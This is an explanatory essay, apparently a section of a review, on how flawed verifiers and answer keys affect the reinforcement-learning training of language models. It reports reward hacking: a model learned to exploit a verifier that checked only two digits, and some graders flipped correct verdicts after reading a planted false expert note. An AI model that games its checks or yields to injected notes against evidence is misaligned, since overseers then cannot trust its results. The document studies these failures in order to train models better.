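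Developers trained summarisers to imitate these sentences and graded the results with ROUGE, the word-overlap score. The four models in the study had learned to add material too, and 73% to 79% of their summaries contained something unsupported by the article. The journalists' additions were presumably true, although the annotators did not check them. Even for the best model, over 90% of additions were wrong, though this figure may be slightly too high because an addition counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. For example, an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London did not mention that the election was in 2016, but the reference summary did. A fifth model also gave the right year, but called him "Zac Goldwin" and described him as seeking to become Labour's candidate.

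ROUGE scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.20 with the annotators' judgements of support and 0.13 with their judgements of truth. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* also notes that a summary full of hallucinations can get a high ROUGE score. Scores for whether the article implied the summary did better, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.26. Using them to choose among the four models' summaries raised the share without unsupported content from 26.9% to 31.5%. But Maynez and colleagues warn that a model could score well on this measure by copying the article's first sentence.

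These models learned by imitation, so the study did not test a reward for overlap with the reference. Such a reward would have encouraged additions like those the journalists made, which the models seldom had the information to make accurately.

### What silence should cost

A grader could instead have compared each summary with the article, but the article neither confirmed nor contradicted most of the additions. Rejecting every unsupported claim would have ruled out three quarters of the journalists' sentences, while rejecting only contradicted claims would have let through many that the models invented.

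Suppose a user asks for a biography of an obscure architect, and the only document is a short obituary that gives her birth year, the town where she worked and one building she designed. The table scores four replies under two rules. The first allows claims the document doesn't mention but none that contradict it, and the second rewards the share of claims the document supports.

| Reply | Silence accepted | Silence counted as an error |
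|---|---|---|
| The three facts in the obituary | 1 | 1 |
| Those three and two true facts that the obituary omits | 1 | 0.6 |
| Those three, an invented prize and an invented quotation | 1 | 0.6 |
| The same three facts with the wrong birth year | 0 | 0.67 |

Neither rule can distinguish the two true additions from the two invented ones. The rule that accepts claims missing from the reference doesn't penalize the inventions. The rule that counts such claims as errors penalizes the true additions as much as the invented ones, and even ranks the reply with the wrong birth year above the longer reply in which everything is true.

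How much silence reveals about a claim depends on how well the documents cover the subject. Let $\pi$ be the share of the policy's claims that are true, $s$ the chance that the documents support a true claim, and $d$ the chance that they contradict a false one. If the documents are silent, the chance that the claim is true is

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{silent})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-d)}$$

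Suppose half of the policy's claims are true. For a famous person, with $s = 0.9$ and $d = 0.3$, the reference's silence lowers the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 12.5%. For the architect, with $s = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$, it lowers the chance only to 47%.

But a policy's claims about the architect are probably less accurate. If only 10% of them are true, an unmentioned claim has a 9% chance of being true. Counting unmentioned claims as errors would then usually be right, but mainly because most of the policy's claims about her are false. Their absence from the documents adds little evidence. As training removes the fabrications, a larger share of the remaining unmentioned claims are true, so the same rule increasingly penalises true claims.

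In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the two rules did about equally well on obscure subjects. But every training prompt had at least three reliable web pages, so the policy never trained on a subject as poorly documented as the architect.

### Wrong and outdated answer keys

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that references are often wrong. In HumanEval, a programming test, 11% of the reference solutions contain errors, as do about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which grades steps of mathematical reasoning. Factual answer keys also go out of date. A key written in early 2024 would give Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, so training on it later would reward an outdated answer and penalise "Paris".

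A wrong answer key may still reward few wrong answers. In one experiment, the labels were the policy's own most common answers. Only 37% of the labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label. If a key gave the wrong birthday for Adam Kalai, a random guess would match it about once in 365 tries, and the main harm would be that the correct date earned no reward.

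The danger is greater when the key and the policy share a mistake, as they might with a popular misconception. Another study in the review put a model's own wrong answers in the key. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. A statistical correction for noisy labels failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

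### How accepted errors can spread

The verifier may accept wrong answers even when the reference is right. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how such mistakes affect training. They divide answers into correct ones ($G$), errors that the verifier accepts ($H$) and answers that it rejects ($N$). Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's answer passes, and $q$ the share of passing answers that are errors. Training raises $p$, but the reward does not depend on $q$.

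Treating training as a smooth climb towards higher reward, they prove that $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 \;>\;0$$

where each $s$ is the gradient of that group's log-probability, the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, since common errors bring in more reward than rare ones. The first term, which they call leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers.

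If the policy could adjust the probability of each group separately, the first term would be −1 and the second $2q$. Accepted errors would then grow relative to correct answers only if they already made up more than half of what passed. A small set of errors can grow relative to correct answers only if learning carries over from one kind of answer to another. For example, if a verifier checks only the year of a birth date, learning the right year makes a fully correct date more likely. But it may increase the probability of dates with an invented day and month more, because they take less knowledge to produce.

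Accuracy falls while reward rises if the growing share of errors among passing answers outweighs the gain from more answers passing. In a simulation, accuracy rose throughout when errors began as 10% of passing answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they began as half.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. They first trained the model to imitate equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier would accept. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. The task made the shortcut unusually easy to find, so the result shows that a model can learn to exploit a flawed verifier, but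 not how common this is.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only the training record of prompts, answers and verdicts can tell whether accepted errors exist or reliably identify them. If the obituary doesn't mention the architect's prize, the record looks the same whether she won it or the policy invented it. A correction based only on this record also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The same limit applies to a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

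These results rule out guarantees, but good guesses are still possible. A developer who knows that the policy often invents prizes could be suspicious of prizes the record doesn't mention, though that knowledge comes from outside the record.

Audits supply such knowledge systematically. In an audit, someone establishes whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues then push down the probability of the errors found, after removing the part of the push that would change the overall pass rate. What accepted errors lose therefore goes to correct answers. If the audits cover every accepted error that the policy still produces, they prove that

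$$q(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, $\kappa$ measures how effectively it can act on the errors, and $D$ is a limit on how strongly the verifier's reward favours errors over correct answers. The initial share of errors fades exponentially, and a stronger correction lowers the bound on what remains. The proof assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

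In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter raised it to 95.2%. For biographies, an audit would mean looking up some of the claims that the documents do not mention. This is slow, but a sample may be enough.

Other evidence suggests that a little checking may not always be enough. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that using a trusted verifier on every tenth training step kept accuracy from stalling, but preventing a collapse required using one on every second step.

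### An experiment with faulty unit tests

Those experiments used planted errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. A later project added about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks, rewarding it for passing the original tests in one condition and the added tests in the other. The conditions were otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps each. Zhang registered the design and main analysis in advance.

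On 292 other tasks, graded with the later tests, the model trained on the original tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower than the other model. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower, well within the 1.5-point loss Zhang had set as the limit for calling the errors benign. Both models improved on their starting point. The faulty tests did distort the training score, which was 8.37 points higher than the other model's.

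Training did not amplify the errors. The share of rewarded programs that failed the later tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no reliable trend. About half of these programs were actually wrong (interval 36% to 61%), and much of the rest failed because of defects in the later tests. On nine of the eleven tasks where such errors were most persistent, the untrained models' passing programs already produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.

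One reason may be that correct and wrong programs that pass get the same reward, so GRPO doesn't favor either when a group contains both. But in about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the later tests, and all the reinforcement went to those programs. Wrong programs also made up only a small share of those that passed, and in the simplest case analyzed by Moya and colleagues, that share is too small to grow.

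Longer runs of 800 steps with two other model families also showed no growth, though for one family the test would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find errors that these could not. The experiment also used programs rather than facts, although a wrong program that passes three tests is somewhat like a biography with an invented detail that no document mentions.

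Zhang could predict most of the problems before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests to flag tasks with faulty checks. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the later tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of these cases. A developer of factual rewards could similarly check a sample of accepted answers against a much wider search.

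### Graders that hold the answer or can look it up

A language model can misgrade an answer even when it has the reference. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, trained a model on 10,000 factual questions, using GPT-4o to compare each reply with the known answer. They note that weaker graders may pass very long wrong answers, which would mislead training, but they give no error rate. Their run with ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 18.9% to 23.6%, so a strong grader with the reference can be good enough to train on. However, GPT-4o also graded that test and may have repeated some of the mistakes it made during training.

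Different graders make different kinds of errors. On one mathematics test in the review by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

Citation checkers make errors in both directions. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had eight language models decide whether a cited web page supported a claim. The 624 pairs of claims and citations came from one long report on 25 topics. Leung and colleagues had altered about 60% of the claims, and only 18.4% of the pairs should have passed. Under their instructions, a claim failed if the page did not mention it.

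The graders rejected between 18% and 47% of supported claims. They caught nearly all of the plainest alterations, such as a claim turned into its opposite, and about 86% of the subtlest. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the graders are too strict.

That conclusion holds for the error rates, but not always for the number of errors. GPT-5.4-mini rejected the fewest supported claims, and its other scores imply that it accepted about 14% of unsupported ones. Because unsupported claims outnumbered supported ones by more than four to one, over 40% of the claims it passed were unsupported. By the same calculation, the strictest grader, gpt-oss-120b, accepted about 2% of unsupported claims, and these made up about 16% of the claims it passed.

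A policy trained with the stricter grader might learn to cite less, since nearly half of its good citations would get no reward, while the more lenient grader would reward more bad citations. Paying for a larger model does not settle which grader to use, because all eight were statistically indistinguishable on this task, even though the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. The report was full of deliberate errors, so the mix of mistakes in ordinary text could be quite different.

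A grader can also find the right evidence and then ignore it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested graders that could run code, query databases and inspect files before judging another model's work. The researchers added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a grader had got right without it, and all four graders changed some correct verdicts on each of the five sets of tasks.

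In 67% and 75% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the grader investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. These two models also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. On four of the five sets, the note was more likely to get good work rejected than bad work accepted.

The experiment involved no training, and a policy cannot normally write its grader's instructions. But some developers screen answers with a weaker grader before a stronger one checks them. Showing the stronger grader the weaker one's verdict could undo much of the benefit of having it check the evidence.

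### When an imperfect check is good enough

None of these errors makes a check useless, and many researchers have trained models successfully with faulty verifiers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains why for errors that occur at random. Let $t$ be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones. The average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

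$$J = t - f$$

If $J$ is positive, training still moves towards right answers, but more slowly. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers. A verifier that misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.8. Zhou's judge without a reference ended up with a $J$ of about 0.06.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in practice. They trained Qwen3 8B on the MBPP programming tasks and corrupted the verdicts at random. With up to 20% noise, the average result was within about 1 percentage point of the result with clean verdicts, and at 30% it was within about 2 points. Their confidence intervals allow larger losses. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, graders that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while graders that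 were at least 92% accurate improved it.

A policy can learn to trigger a verifier's systematic errors but not its random ones, so the error rate alone does not determine the outcome. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, verifiers that wrongly rejected certain right answers mostly slowed learning, much as random errors did. Verifiers that wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature could make accuracy stall or collapse, and overall error rates did not predict which would happen. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the verifier accepted answers with another feature only half the time, the policy did not exploit that feature.

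The policy must also produce wrongly accepted answers often enough for training to reinforce them, so a verifier's record with one policy is a poor guide to its safety with another. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, so there is little direct evidence about factual questions.

An accepted error spreads only if it scores higher than the alternatives, so gaps in the documents are less dangerous than they look by these standards. The gaps are systematic, because the same pages leave out the same information every time, and a policy can reach them just by adding details. But when the verifier accepts claims the documents don't address, the architect's biography scores 1 with or without the invented prize and quotation, so training neither encourages nor discourages inventing them.

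A bonus for answers that a learned judge prefers could break that tie in favour of the inventions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used such a bonus, worth 0.1, but combined it with a reward that counted a claim as an error if the reference was silent on it. Under their formula, the two inventions would lower the accuracy part of the biography's score from 0.75 to 0.5, which is more than the bonus could offset.
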